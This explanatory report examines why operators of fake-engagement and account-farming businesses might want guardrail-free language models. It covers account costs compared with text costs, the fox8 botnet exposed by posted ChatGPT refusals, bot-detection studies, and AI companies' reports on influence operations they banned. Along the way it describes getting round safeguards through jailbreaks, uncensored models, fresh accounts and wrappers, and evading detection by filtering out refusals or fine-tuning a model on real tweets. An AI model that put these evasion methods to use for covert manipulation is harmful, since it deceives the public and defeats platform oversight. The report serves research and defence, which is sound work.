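# Demand for guardrail-free language models in fake engagement and account farming, and what it means for safeguards

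## How fake engagement is produced and where a language model fits

Fake engagement consists of likes, follows, comments, reviews or views made to look as if they came from independent people. It depends on account farming, which means creating and maintaining many accounts to use or sell. Before ChatGPT existed, *Black Market Social Media Manipulation*, a study by NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, already described a surprisingly open industry that supplied manipulation software, fictitious accounts and ways to pass phone checks.

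Operators can now add a language model, a program that writes text on request, to these older methods. Most well-known models come with safeguards, or guardrails, meaning any measures that limit harmful use. The safeguard users notice most is the refusal, in which the model declines a request because of its training or a filter. Some people who run fake accounts look for models that never refuse. Whether they need one depends on the work they do, much of which involves no text.

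### Who buys it

Marketers buy engagement to make a product or an influencer look popular. Scammers want fake accounts that pose as satisfied investors in a fraudulent coin, and promoters of adult content use attractive fake profiles to steer people towards paid pages. Political clients pay for the appearance of grassroots support.

The best evidence on how fake engagement divides between political and non-political uses comes from a test purchase. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest of the Riga centre's yearly tests. In autumn 2025 the team registered 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 harmless posts and bought engagement for them from ten commercial providers. About 30,000 accounts delivered it. Apart from these posts, the accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams, advertising and other non-political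 material. The political share has grown from year to year and included content about Indian politicians, attacks on Argentina's president and, new in 2025, praise of China's armed forces. The sample covers only cheap bots for hire, so it would miss a government service that keeps its own accounts.

The price of fake accounts also reflects political demand. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks the price of getting a fake account past a platform's phone check. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, reports that this price rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections. It found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can post about another's election without readers noticing that it is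 foreign.

The large platforms forbid accounts that deceive people about who runs them and forbid buying or selling engagement. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans buying and selling fake reviews, including AI-written ones. It also bans buying and selling fake followers or views if the buyer knew or should have known that they were fake and that they misrepresented the buyer's influence for a commercial purpose.

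### The production chain

Doublespeed, an American startup, openly combines services that usually come from several underground suppliers. 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* reported in October 2025 that Doublespeed was offering to let clients "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts", in clear violation of every major platform's rules. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had invested $1 million in the company. Doublespeed did not answer the reporters' questions, so outsiders know about its methods from its advertising and from a hacker who later broke in.

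Most platforms text a code to each new user, so opening an account usually requires a phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for customers. The University of Cambridge describes small vendors that also create accounts by hand and farm them. Larger vendors take bulk orders and run customer support. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms.

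A language model contributes little at this stage beyond code. It can write or repair the software that fills in registration forms, and a coding assistant will probably treat that as ordinary automation unless the request reveals its purpose. Futurism's *Spam as Service* quotes a post in which one of Doublespeed's founders called Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, "truly our third cofounder". This is a founder's boast about programming, and it doesn't show which model writes the accounts' posts. Still, a company in this trade praises a mainstream product by name and has evidently not found its safeguards much of an obstacle.

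New accounts look suspicious, so operators next make them look established. Each account needs a face, a biography, some history and a plausible pattern of use. Platforms also check the device behind an account, so Doublespeed uses a phone farm, a bank of real phones run by software so that each account appears to have its own device. The company promised on its site to imitate "natural user interaction on physical devices". Members of underground forums also discuss phone farms. The language model is used to invent the people behind the accounts, including their names, hobbies and a few weeks of small talk. It is unlikely to refuse, since novelists, game designers and software testers routinely ask for invented people.

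A language model saves the most labour in writing posts and replies. Operators used to paste the same comment everywhere or pay people to vary it. A model can vary it endlessly, in most languages, and can fit a reply to the post above it. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tested this by automating the process of making and publishing posts. They kept a list of prompts in a spreadsheet, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write each post and another service to make the pictures and videos, and published the results through their fake accounts with commercial scheduling software. The system needed no human input after the initial set-up and worked on all the platforms in the experiment. The posts were deliberately non-political and innocuous, as most commercial spam is. Doublespeed described a similar process in which AI generates the accounts and posts, and a human does the last 5 percent as "touch up".

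Whether a model refuses at this stage depends on the content. It will nearly always write a friendly remark about a skin cream, but it may well decline to write sexual messages, abuse of an ethnic group, or a pitch for an investment that the prompt describes as a fraud. If nobody monitors the pipeline, the software may publish a refusal as the comment. This creates a self-revealing post, a public post in which the model's own words show that the account is automated.

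The accounts then have to interact. Likes, follows and views need software and devices but no writing, so they don't involve a language model that could refuse. Replies do need writing, and the way they are used seems to be changing. Cyabra, a company that sells detection of fake accounts, compared older bot networks with recent ones for the Riga centre's report. The older accounts mostly posted on their own pages and boosted one another, while the newer ones place short, relevant comments under posts by journalists and influencers, which already have real readers. In the discussion of Russian drones entering Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra judged 22% of 3,622 profiles to be fake. That percentage deserves less trust than the description of the behaviour, because Cyabra's own analysts did the checking and its detection system is proprietary. Writing such a reply is an everyday task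 for a language model, which has to read a post and write two sentences in the same tone.

The last step is to sell either the accounts or their activity. Providers sell engagement in fixed packages, such as 100 likes or 1,000 views. The Riga team paid €121 for comments on its test advertisements and received 17,442, or about 0.7 euro cents each. That is lower than the price per comment ordered, because Instagram bots delivered more than three times what the team had ordered. The sums are modest. One provider, apparently based in Russia, took in about $265,000 through a single cryptocurrency address over 26 months, or roughly $10,000 a month, though it may well use other addresses. A language model can write the sales page and answer customers' questions, and neither task would prompt a refusal.

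Doublespeed is at the expensive end of the market and charges $1,500 to $7,500 a month, according to Futurism. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* reported that a hacker had taken control of more than 1,000 of the company's smartphones, which ran at least hundreds of AI-generated accounts. Many of the accounts promoted products without the disclosure that advertising rules require. The hacker had told the company about the vulnerability on October 31, 2025, and still had access when the article appeared in December. 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* reported a later break-in, in which somebody tried to make the accounts post memes calling its investor a16z the "antichrist".

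A language model therefore saves labour in a business that is already largely automated. Research on the criminal underground suggests the same. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts and found that generative AI had caused little disruption to cybercrime in general. The exceptions were fields that had relied on automation for years, including social media bots, search-engine fraud and some romance scams. Those who adopted AI mostly used mainstream products rather than tools built for crime.

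### One comment, or one of ten thousand

Suppose someone asks a model for a two-sentence comment saying that a certain rucksack held up well during a wet week in Scotland. The person may own the rucksack but write poor English. A shop may want sample text for a new website. Or an operator with ten thousand fake accounts may be about to post the comment from one of them. The request is word for word the same in each case. Whether the comment is fake depends on who posts it, how many times, and what experience they have of the product, and none of that is in the request.

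The central difficulty for refusals is that the input doesn't contain the fact that separates an honest request from a dishonest one, and better training does not change that. A model that refused to write product comments would turn away many honest people to inconvenience a few operators, but writing them also helps those operators.

In extreme cases, the request itself suggests fake engagement. Asking for two hundred reviews in the voices of two hundred different customers is suspicious, although a developer testing a filter for fake reviews might ask for exactly that. A user who says the comments are for a bot network reveals the purpose outright. But an experienced operator has no reason to explain, and asking for the reviews one at a time would remove the first clue too.

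The company that runs the model can detect patterns across requests and accounts that aren't visible in any single request the model receives. One such pattern is ten thousand rucksack comments from one customer, or from forty customers who signed up in the same week and use the same instructions.

A model can recognise sexual bait, threats, impersonation of a named person and open fraud from the wording of a single message, and so can refuse to write them. We would therefore expect demand for models without guardrails to come mainly from operators who produce such content, and relatively little to come from sellers of likes and product comments.

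### Safeguards and the ways around them

Developers train models to refuse certain requests. The company offering a model may add filters that check what users send and what the model returns. Other measures apply to the customer instead of the text: phone or identity checks at sign-up, logs of use, and bans. Some companies also offer verified access, which means looser limits for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card*, for instance, lists a model for cybersecurity work that only approved customers may use.

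Nearly all of this depends on the model being hosted, meaning that people reach it through a company's website or programming interface, where the company can log use and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, alter them and run the result. The download includes the model's trained refusals, but the developer can't see how people use the model or ban them from using it.

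Three ways around these safeguards recur in the documented cases. A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. An uncensored model is an open-weight model altered or trained to refuse rarely. A fresh account lets a banned customer return to the same hosted model under another name.

Some buyers let a middleman choose the model. The middleman sells a wrapper service, a chatbot with its own name that passes requests to another company's model. Switching to a different model or tool, such as a wrapper, after a refusal or a ban is called displacement. The easier it is to switch, the less one company's safeguards achieve on their own.

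The trade in new language model accounts overlaps with the trade in fake social media profiles. OpenAI's help page *How many times can I use the same phone number* gives a limit of three verifications per phone number, a safeguard that applies to accounts regardless of content. A vendor with thousands of SIM cards has thousands of numbers to verify accounts with, and COTSI's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the services for which such vendors sell verifications.

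### What accounts cost and what text costs

If writing were expensive, a free model on the operator's own computer would be attractive for its price alone, whether or not it refused some requests. Public prices can be used to check whether writing is expensive.

For accounts there is the Cambridge index, which its makers presented in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*. Software collects daily prices and stocks from large vendors of phone verifications, covering 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, and the index averages the prices, giving more weight to vendors with more to sell. The averages below are for the year to July 2025. (The index is not wholly independent of the Riga experiment cited above. A company called Trementum helped to build the one and carried out the other.)

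For text, take 1,000 accounts that each post one short reply a day for a month, which makes 30,000 replies. Let the model read 500 tokens for each, enough for some instructions and the post it is answering, and write 60. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so the reply runs to some 45 words. The month then takes 15 million tokens of input and 1.8 million of output. At the September 2026 list prices of OpenAI, its cheapest current model, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written:

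15 × $0.10 + 1.8 × $0.50 = $1.50 + $0.90 = $2.40

| Purchase | Unit price | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 verifications, Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| 1,000 verifications, Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| 1,000 verifications, United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| 1,000 verifications, United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| 1,000 verifications, Russia | $0.08 | $80 |
| 30,000 replies, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 read, $0.50 written (per million tokens) | $2.40 |
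| 30,000 replies, GPT-6 Sol | $2 read, $10 written | $48 |
| 30,000 replies, GPT-6 Astra | $10 read, $50 written | $240 |

With the cheap model, a month of writing for 1,000 American accounts costs about 1% as much as verifying them. The choice of company hardly matters, since Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* has the same two prices for short prompts. A 45-word remark about a rucksack doesn't need a top model, which would raise the cost of the text to $240, nearly as much as the American verifications and more than the British or Russian ones.

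Generating text is also quickly getting cheaper. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was cutting the price of its then cheapest model by roughly 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20. The same 30,000 replies would have cost about $26 before the cut and $5.16 after it.

Accounts are also cheap. "The costs are absolutely trivial," Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, told reporters in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post. But accounts still cost far more than the text, and their price varies with things that governments and platforms control. The Cambridge team attributes the 49-fold gap between Japan and the United Kingdom to the cost of SIM cards and rules on photo identification.

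The comparison suggests that price is a poor reason to want a guardrail-free model, at least for short comments. Refusals also add little to the bill. If a model declined one request in ten and the operator sent those 3,000 again, the bill would rise by 24 cents. But a refusal can stall an unattended pipeline, or be posted publicly and reveal that the account uses a language model. An operator who wants a model that never refuses may therefore want reliability as much as forbidden content.

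The sum leaves out phones, mobile connections, staff, failed verifications and the loss of accounts that platforms remove. Most of what it omits would add to the costs other than text. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At the lower rate, verifying 1,000 accounts at the average American price would cost about $1,240 if the vendor charges for failures. Five weeks after buying engagement, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts that delivered it, the highest rate since their test began. Removals ranged from 4% on TikTok to 96% on the Russian network VKontakte. Pictures and video also cost more than text, though €10 still bought thousands of images or hundreds of clips.

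Two omissions, however, narrow the gap between the cost of accounts and the cost of text. Reasoning models use extra tokens, which the customer pays for, so a careless choice of settings could multiply the $2.40. An operator can also buy ready-made accounts instead of registering new ones with phone numbers. The Riga team found Instagram and X accounts on sale for €8 to €13 per 1,000, or around one euro cent each, far below the average price of a verification. These are probably the most disposable accounts on the market. At that price, 1,000 accounts would cost only a few times as much as the month's text.

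## The fox8 botnet: fake accounts exposed by a model's refusals

In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Yang and Menczer at Indiana University found a network of fake Twitter accounts that had been posting the chatbot's refusals. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), they named the network fox8 after one of the websites it promoted. The case is old for this field, but it shows in detail how refusals can damage an operation, and researchers still test detectors on the network's accounts.

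### From a phrase to a network

Yang and Menczer searched tweets from October 2022 to late April 2023 for "as an ai language model", a phrase that often appeared in ChatGPT's refusals at the time. They credit the idea to two Twitter users. The search returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, and most of those accounts were probably innocent. The researchers checked 100 of them by hand and judged that 76 belonged to people who were posting or sharing ChatGPT's output, while the other 24 looked like bots.

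Several of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites, so the researchers selected every account in their results that linked to any of them, 1,140 in all. The sites posed as news outlets but copied all their articles from publishers such as Vox and Forbes, and their pop-ups urged visitors to install suspicious software. All three domains were registered within two days in February 2023. The count excludes any account in the operation that never posted the refusal phrase, because the researchers used that phrase to find candidates.

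Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, so the operator may have bought or hijacked them. They used stolen selfies, commonly mentioned cryptocurrency in their profiles and posted mainly about it. Each had about 14 followers inside the network, and Yang and Menczer considered this uniformity engineered. Replies linked 0.2% of pairs of fox8 accounts, compared with 0.016% of pairs among the other accounts that had used the phrase. On average, 26% of an account's output was original posts, 36% replies, and the rest retweets and quotes. Only about 3% of the tweets linked to the three websites.

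### What the model had refused

Yang and Menczer collected up to 200 recent tweets from each account and found 1,205 self-revealing posts, which they sorted by hand.

| What the post reveals | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A request for harmful, hateful or negative content | 980 | 81% |
| A task the model could not do, such as opening a tweet | 148 | 12% |
| A request for other forbidden content, such as investment advice | 49 | 4% |
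| Positive content in which the model mentioned being an AI | 23 | 2% |
| Other | 5 | under 1% |

Yang and Menczer point out that malicious prompts are more likely to produce a refusal, whereas a successful request for a cheerful comment leaves no trace. The first row therefore doesn't mean that the operator mostly asked for abuse. The second row matters for demand because a model without guardrails can't open a tweet either. About one in seven of these posts had nothing to do with forbidden content.

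Refusals were also left in much milder content. A Washington Post story carried by the Anchorage Daily News (2024) collected examples from across the web. A Medium post of tips for content creators began with a refusal to write promotional material with affiliate links, and an Amazon product's name was a chatbot's message that it had received no input.

When an account posts a model's refusal, the operator loses one easily replaced comment, but the refusal also reveals that the account is automated. This can be serious because a researcher can use one such account to find the rest through shared links or followers. Even an operator who only sells praise for skin cream therefore has a reason to want a model that never refuses.

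### Filtering instead of switching

Operators could avoid this kind of exposure by checking text for refusals before posting it. Yang and Menczer expected them to adopt keyword filters or move to models without safeguards. Menczer made the same prediction in an article republished by Stuff (2026), which called the fox8 coders "a bit sloppy".

Keyword filters are cheap, but they go out of date. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) had to compile a separate list of refusal phrases for each model. When GPT-5 declined to repeat a text because of its length, the reply typically contained none of the phrases collected earlier. A second language model makes a better filter. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), an experiment with AI-edited and AI-written posts, used one to remove refusals from its data because it worked better than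 keywords. Checking 30,000 replies this way would cost about 50 cents with GPT-6 Luna, at 160 input tokens per check.

How good does the filter have to be? Suppose a model declines 1% of requests and the filter catches nine refusals out of ten, so that one published post in 1,000 is a refusal. The chance that an account with 150 such posts has exposed itself at least once is

1 − 0.999^150 ≈ 14%

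In a network of 1,000 accounts, that would expose about 140. A filter that catches 99 out of 100 refusals would cut that to about 15. Researchers can therefore still find many accounts when the filter is mediocre, but a good filter costs so little that avoiding exposure is a weak reason for an operator to give up a mainstream model.

Many operators don't seem to filter at all. A researcher quoted in DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) doubted that anyone was reading one network's posts before they went out, given the number of mistakes. A model that rarely refuses has some appeal for operators this careless, but it doesn't stop them from publishing mistakes. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes 686 political reply accounts on X (formerly Twitter) whose operator switched from OpenAI to an uncensored model called Dolphin. After the switch,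 the accounts still published the model's name, pieces of their instructions and a refusal, because the operator was still posting text that nobody had read.

### Whether the signal still works

A self-revealing post is still strong evidence against an account that poses as an ordinary person. But searching for refusals has become a much less useful way to find networks. The wording varies between models, and people quote refusals as jokes. Twitter also ended free data access for researchers in 2023, and Yang and Menczer warned that this might make it impossible to repeat their search.

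Descriptions of later networks rely on other clues. In 2025, Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who had co-written the study of the 686 accounts, discussed another set of AI-driven political accounts with NBC News. The researchers wouldn't say exactly how they had found them, but the accounts were created around three particular days and repeated similar sentiments in quick succession. Sometimes they replied to a post by repeating it word for word. The Insider reported a similar pattern in an American network that Clemson had helped to detect, where a quarter of the posts appeared at a rate of more than 200 words per minute. AI companies can also look for misuse of their own models, as OpenAI did when it reported fake accounts on X that mostly commented on sport.

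Ordinary users have learned to recognise bots by their writing style rather than by leaked refusals. Willison (2026), a software developer, complained in a February blog post about bots that reply with bland remarks and often add a question to prolong the exchange. The software is known in the trade as "reply guy tools". Asking a model for a bland remark wouldn't trigger a refusal, so these bots produce few refusals that could be posted by accident.

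In July 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the removal of 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies, which suggests how common such bots are. Bier didn't explain how X had identified the accounts, and the company has an interest in looking effective. According to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, he said that most of the accounts posted "thought-leadership slop" about AI in the hope of attracting paid promotion deals. Some spammers had used Grok, the chatbot built into X, until the company blocked that method, so they were apparently content with a mainstream chatbot.

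### Detecting the text itself

Detection software mostly failed to recognise the fox8 bots in 2023, so it may also miss similar accounts that don't post self-revealing tweets. Botometer, a tool that rates Twitter accounts on more than 1,000 features, caught almost none of the 1,140 bots at the threshold the researchers chose. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, put the probability of AI authorship near zero even for the self-revealing tweets.

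OpenAI's own detector did better. It recognised the self-revealing tweets, though its scores for the others were scattered across the whole range. Yang and Menczer then averaged the scores for each account and compared the bots with 1,140 human accounts. The bots averaged 57.7 out of 100 and the humans 48.6. With the best cut-off, the method reached an F1 score of 0.84. (F1 combines the share of bots caught with the share of flagged accounts that really are bots, and 1 is perfect.)

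The method failed on ordinary Twitter users. It flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, or 41%. The researchers inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Short posts caused many of the errors. "Thank you" and "amen" each scored above 60. OpenAI later withdrew the detector as unreliable.

Newer detectors are considerably better, as long as the operator uses a standard model. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated about half a million posts on controversial topics, using both ordinary models and versions fine-tuned (given extra training) on real tweets to imitate their style. Fine-tuning took at most three hours and cost no more than $26 per model. The table shows the share of posts that detectors and people classified correctly when GPT-4o wrote from a description of a topic and a stance.

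| Judge | Standard GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on that model's output | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, without further training | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

Half of the posts given to the detectors were written by humans, so GPTZero did no better than chance on the fine-tuned model. An operator might therefore want a customised model for its writing style, even if refusals weren't a problem. The operator wouldn't necessarily need an open-weight model, since Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service.

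Bots are much easier to detect from many of an account's posts than from one. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on messages in which models imitated real Reddit and Telegram users, then tested them on fox8. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5. On single fox8 posts, existing detectors had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.62, and the best new one reached 0.72. Averaging detector scores over all of an account's posts raised the best AUC to 0.99, and 20 posts were enough for about 0.97.

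These results may overstate how well the detectors work. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that the fox8 bots predate today's models and were relatively easy to spot, since they had revealed themselves. The comparison is also uneven, because the human tweets in the dataset date from years before ChatGPT. The system in *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) classified 98.46% of the fox8 test accounts correctly using profiles, behaviour and text. It scored the same using profiles alone, but only 82% using tweets alone. A detector that scores highly on fox8 may therefore have learned to recognise one operator's profiles and little about AI writing.

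When bots are rare, even an excellent detector can flag more people than bots. Suppose 1% of accounts are bots, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 2% of people. Among 10,000 accounts, it would flag 95 bots and 198 people. Trokhymovych and colleagues therefore advise against automatic bans and want a person to review any punishment.

### Flirting accounts on X in 2026

A case from September 2026 shows how little outsiders can now establish from a conversation. Malwarebytes' *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* (2026) examines accounts that chat with users and steer them towards paid adult pages. The evidence is screenshots and recordings from Álvaro Martínez Majado, a developer who heads a digital rights organisation. Malwarebytes sells security software and advertises its scam checker below the article, but it is careful not to overstate what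 the material proves.

The screenshots show different accounts using similar openings and asking the same questions about where Majado lived and worked. They also show replies that a fixed script would be unlikely to contain. Majado sent one account an instruction, encoded in hexadecimal, to answer "Pineapple", and it did. In another exchange, Majado asked for a reply of exactly 12 characters. The account sent "Imnotabotfr", which has 11, and then acknowledged the mistake. Accounts also sent voice notes that included a username or a number Majado had supplied.

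Malwarebytes infers from this that a script handles the sales pitch and a language model handles unexpected questions. That is plausible because language models often miscount characters. But a person could have typed some of the replies, and a programmer could have built a decoder into a simple bot. The company says the tests do not identify the technology or the people behind the accounts.

The accounts stayed in character when Majado tried to expose them. If a language model was writing the replies, it may have been an uncensored one, or a mainstream one that didn't refuse mild flirting. A filter may also have removed any refusals before they reached the chat.

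## Comment networks and spam run on ChatGPT and Claude

Majado could only guess what was writing the flirting accounts' replies, but a company that hosts a model can read the requests. OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports about operations they have banned. The reports describe who the operators were, what they asked the model to do and, where the companies could trace it, what happened to the text afterwards. They show in unusual detail what people who run fake accounts want from a model. But the companies are writing about their own products, and they choose which cases to publish.

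### Website spam written as marketing

A security company, rather than an AI company, documented the clearest case of ordinary commercial spam. In April 2025, SentinelOne's *AkiraBot* described a program that had been posting advertisements through contact forms and chat windows on small businesses' websites since at least September 2024. They promoted a search-engine optimisation service, which promises to move a website up Google's results. According to 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web With SEO Spam*, the service cost about $30 a month and was a scam.

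SentinelOne, a security company, learned how the operator used a language model from archives of the program's code and logs. For each target, the program collected text from the website and sent it with a message template to GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model. The program told the model to act as an assistant that writes marketing messages, and the model returned a short pitch that mentioned what the business did. Every message was different, so spam filters couldn't block them just by matching repeated text.

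SentinelOne reports no refusals. A model would have had little apparent reason to refuse, because honest web designers send similar messages to potential customers. The operator put far more work into hiding where the traffic came from and getting past CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep automated programs out, than into the messages.

The requests were much more suspicious when viewed together. Every version of the program used one of two OpenAI keys, which identify a customer's software to the company. The program had been running for months by the time SentinelOne shared its research and OpenAI disabled a key.

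The program's logs list more than 420,000 website domains as targets. SentinelOne's figure of 80,000 successfully spammed domains comes only from the January 2025 archives, which also recorded 11,000 failures. Dividing 80,000 by 420,000 therefore doesn't give the program's success rate. Neither number measures how many business owners replied or paid.

### Comments in batches

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI called the operation "Fish Food". The users mostly wrote their prompts in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English and Spanish, some of which appeared under Rybar's name. The main user also requested batches of English comments, and OpenAI found exact copies of many of them on X and Telegram accounts with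 no declared connection to Rybar.

In one of these batches, the user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most viewed tweet was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers and had more than 150,000 views. The least viewed was posted by an account with 827 followers and had 57 views. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text.

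The six tweets suggest that the text was the least valuable part of the operation, because anyone could have produced it for a fraction of a cent, while an account with 600,000 followers is hard to replace. But six tweets are a small sample, and follower counts don't fully explain the difference in views, since the larger account also got over three times as many views per follower.

OpenAI reports no refusals in this case. It doesn't explain how it first noticed the accounts, and it couldn't establish how the comments got from ChatGPT to X and Telegram. The main user also had ChatGPT edit sales material for covert campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had an annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI found no real-world activity that matched these proposals.

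The same report covers "Trolling Stone", a network that defended a Russian man arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. The name refers to its comments under posts by the Argentinian edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had written about the case. One of the users, a contractor in Pakistan, had instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account. At that rate, the month of short replies for 1,000 accounts priced earlier at $2.40 would still cost only $48.

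Some of the network's prompts asked for comments that would comply with Meta's rules. An operator who wants comments to stay online has to satisfy the platform's moderators, and a model without guardrails is of limited use for that.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Kenyan marketer who ordered tweets in a similar way. The marketer supplied the talking points and had Claude turn them into batches of exactly 50 tweets that looked spontaneous. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The marketer used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands. Praise for a minister is ordinary political speech when a real supporter posts it, so Claude had as little reason to refuse the political tweets as the advertisements.

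### How far the comments spread

Both companies rate the reach of influence operations on a scale from one to six. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, introduced it. Nimmo devised it because outsiders can rarely tell whether an operation has changed anyone's mind. They usually don't know what the operators hoped to achieve, and many other things influence public opinion at the same time. But outsiders can observe whether a message spreads beyond the community where the operation planted it, which Nimmo calls a breakout.

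| Category | How far the message spreads |
|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading on them |
| Three | It spreads to several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media report or reproduce it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it |
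| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

A breakout has to involve real people, so an operation can't raise its rating by having its own accounts like and share one another's posts. Nimmo's example is a Polish network that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes in 2017 but was in Category One because nobody else took up the message.

A higher category doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. OpenAI put Fish Food, whose tweet was seen 150,000 times, at the top of Category Three. It put Trolling Stone at the bottom of Category Four because some regional news outlets in Argentina appeared to have published its articles. Yet Trolling Stone's typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions.

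The companies also apply the scale loosely. Anthropic placed an operator in Bangladesh in Category Three. The operator's videos appeared on three platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they had reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. An operation on several platforms with no breakout belongs in Category Two under Nimmo's definitions.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for campaigns that depend on going viral but misses those that try to build relationships or become part of a community. The paper's main example is a commercial service that Anthropic exposed in 2025.

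### Models that help to run the accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes that service, which promoted political messages for paying clients in several countries. The service ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own persona and political leaning. It used Claude to write the personas, their replies and prompts for image generators, and to evaluate the resulting images. It also used Claude to choose whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts, based on the client's aims.

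In this last task, a language model chose which posts should get a like, although likes generally don't involve one. An account that reacts selectively is presumably harder to recognise as a bot than one that likes everything on a list.

Anthropic mentions no refusals. The service promoted moderate political views and aimed for steady contact with real users, and none of its posts went viral. Anthropic reports that the service "engaged with" tens of thousands of authentic accounts. This may only mean that the bots responded to that many people, and Anthropic doesn't say how many answered. The company thought the messages resembled those of state campaigns but couldn't confirm any link. Its investigators found the service using tools that summarise large numbers of conversations and classifiers, which are programs that flag potentially harmful requests and replies.

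A Chinese group used ChatGPT less ambitiously, as a writer and office assistant. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described the group's campaign, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators probably belonged to a social media team at a private technology company that worked for provincial governments. Posing as Americans, they posted comments and cartoons on X that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and linked to genuine news stories about the subject.

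They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and used it to extract usernames and prepare data for spreadsheets. OpenAI doesn't mention ChatGPT refusing any of these requests, and social media managers at ordinary companies need much the same software. The operators had ChatGPT edit their work reports, one of which discussed how to build believable everyday personas on Facebook and keep backup accounts.

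The model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as "Teacher Li". OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the group's own activity. It doesn't say how many accounts there were or how it found them. It doesn't rate this campaign separately, but it rated "Tech and Tariffs", a second Chinese campaign in the same report, as Category One.

### Nine influence operations from 2026

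Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations. Some have little to do with the trade in fake engagement, but together they show the range of tasks that operators gave to one mainstream model.

| Operator | Main work given to Claude | Size | Refusals reported | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts | Daily content for one radio station | Naming real people as militants | Four |
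| French advertising agency | Rewriting news with a political slant | About 70 fake news sites, over 300 X accounts | None | Two |
| Istanbul technology company targeting Malaysia | Software to run fake accounts, false dossiers | About 1,000 X accounts | Several, one over a defamatory dossier | Two |
| People producing content for Russian state media | Articles, broadcast captions | Four Claude accounts | None, but it marked some claims as unverified | Not rated |
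| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, personas, posts | Three Claude accounts | None | Three |
| One person in Bangladesh | Invented news in Bengali | 29 Claude accounts, at least 1,500 headlines | None | Three |
| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonating an activist, writing posts | At least four people | None | Two |
| Kenyan marketer | Political tweets | One Claude account | None | One |
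| Operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Reports, profiles of politicians, UN testimony | About 300 fake influencer accounts | None | Three |

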